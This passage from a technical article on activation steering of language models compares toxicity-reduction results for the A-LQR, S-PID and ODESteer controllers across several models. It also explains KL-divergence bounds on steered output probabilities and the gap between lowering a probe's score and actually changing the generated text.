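To measure toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues ran five trials of 1,000 prompts and counted the continuations that a classifier labelled toxic. S-PID, one of their baselines, uses the same targets as A-LQR but doesn't use Jacobians. It computes each edit from the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) had introduced this approach to steering.

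| Model | Toxic, unedited | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.58% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 12.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.40% | 1.02% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.68% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | – | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.83 |
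| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | – | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 7.89 |

A-LQR has the lowest toxicity in every row, and a rate of 0.12% is only six texts out of 5,000. On Qwen2.5-3B it more than doubled the perplexity, although S-PID did far worse, with a perplexity of 376. Since the two methods share a target, this suggests that planning with Jacobians helps. On Qwen2.5-32B the two methods perform almost equally, so the target and the use of feedback probably explain much of the improvement there.

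On TruthfulQA, A-LQR raised the combined score of Qwen2.5-32B from 55.3% to 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for S-PID. With A-LQR, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. None of the bounds limits this kind of capability loss, because they apply only to the distance from a target.

The researchers also steered models towards arbitrary concepts after the prompt "Once upon a time" and had another model count how many stories contained the concept. The share changed with λ, but the relationship differed between concepts. A target of λ = 1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed share of stories, even when the controller reaches it exactly.

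### A bound on the output probabilities

Only the unembedding follows the last layer, so a bound there can apply directly to the output. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector u to the final activation. This changes the token scores by Wu, where W is the unembedding matrix.

They measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities and is zero if the probabilities don't change. They prove that the divergence for the next token is at most ½‖Wu‖², whatever text precedes it. For small edits, they approximate the divergence as half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its original probability.

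Suppose there are two equally likely tokens and the edit raises the score of one.

| Rise in score | Actual divergence | Approximation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 8 |

Both figures become less accurate as the edit grows. The bound is much worse for a real vocabulary because it adds up the changes for all tokens, however improbable. If an edit moves 128,000 scores up or down by 0.1 each, the bound is 640, while the approximation is at most 0.005.

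A tighter bound on the divergence is an eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest score changes. If u grows gradually from zero to its full size, the divergence equals an integral of the variance of the score changes along the way, and that variance is at most a quarter of the squared gap. In the example with 128,000 tokens, the gap is 0.2, so the bound is 0.005.

This holds for any preceding text, so the bounds for successive tokens add up to a bound for the whole text. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.005 means that no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points. If each token has that bound, the total after 100 tokens is at most 0.5, and the limit rises to 50 points. This guarantees behaviour for short answers without a probe, but the limit soon becomes too loose to be of much use as answers get longer.

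The guarantee limits how much the text can change but doesn't ensure that it changes in the right way. To steer the change, Entesari and colleagues sample responses, score them with a reward function and adjust u to raise the reward. A penalty based on their approximation discourages large changes. They report the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. They also prove that the error in the penalty's gradient, relative to the gradient of the true divergence over the whole text, grows with the square of the edits' size, but they say this doesn't guarantee accuracy for large interventions.

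### From the score to the text

Suppose later layers determine how toxic the text is from the first coordinate of an activation, while the probe uses w = (3, 4). The step (−0.6, −0.8) halves the probe's score, from 10 to 5, but lowers the first coordinate only from 2 to 1.4. If those layers instead use 4 times the first coordinate minus 3 times the second, the step has no effect on the text. The theorem holds in both cases, and the probe's score falls by the same amount.

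The same applies to the barrier function in ODESteer and the target in A-LQR. A stricter limit makes this worse. It strengthens the guarantee about the score, but it also pushes activations further from the ones the researchers used to fit the score, so there is less reason to trust it.

Sampling the output avoids the problem. If 1,000 independently chosen prompts produce no toxic text, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of prompts of the same kind would produce any. This bound holds for any edit, however large or nonlinear, and needs no assumption about the layers. It doesn't cover other kinds of prompts, including those designed to defeat the steering, and it still depends on a classifier to decide what counts as toxic.
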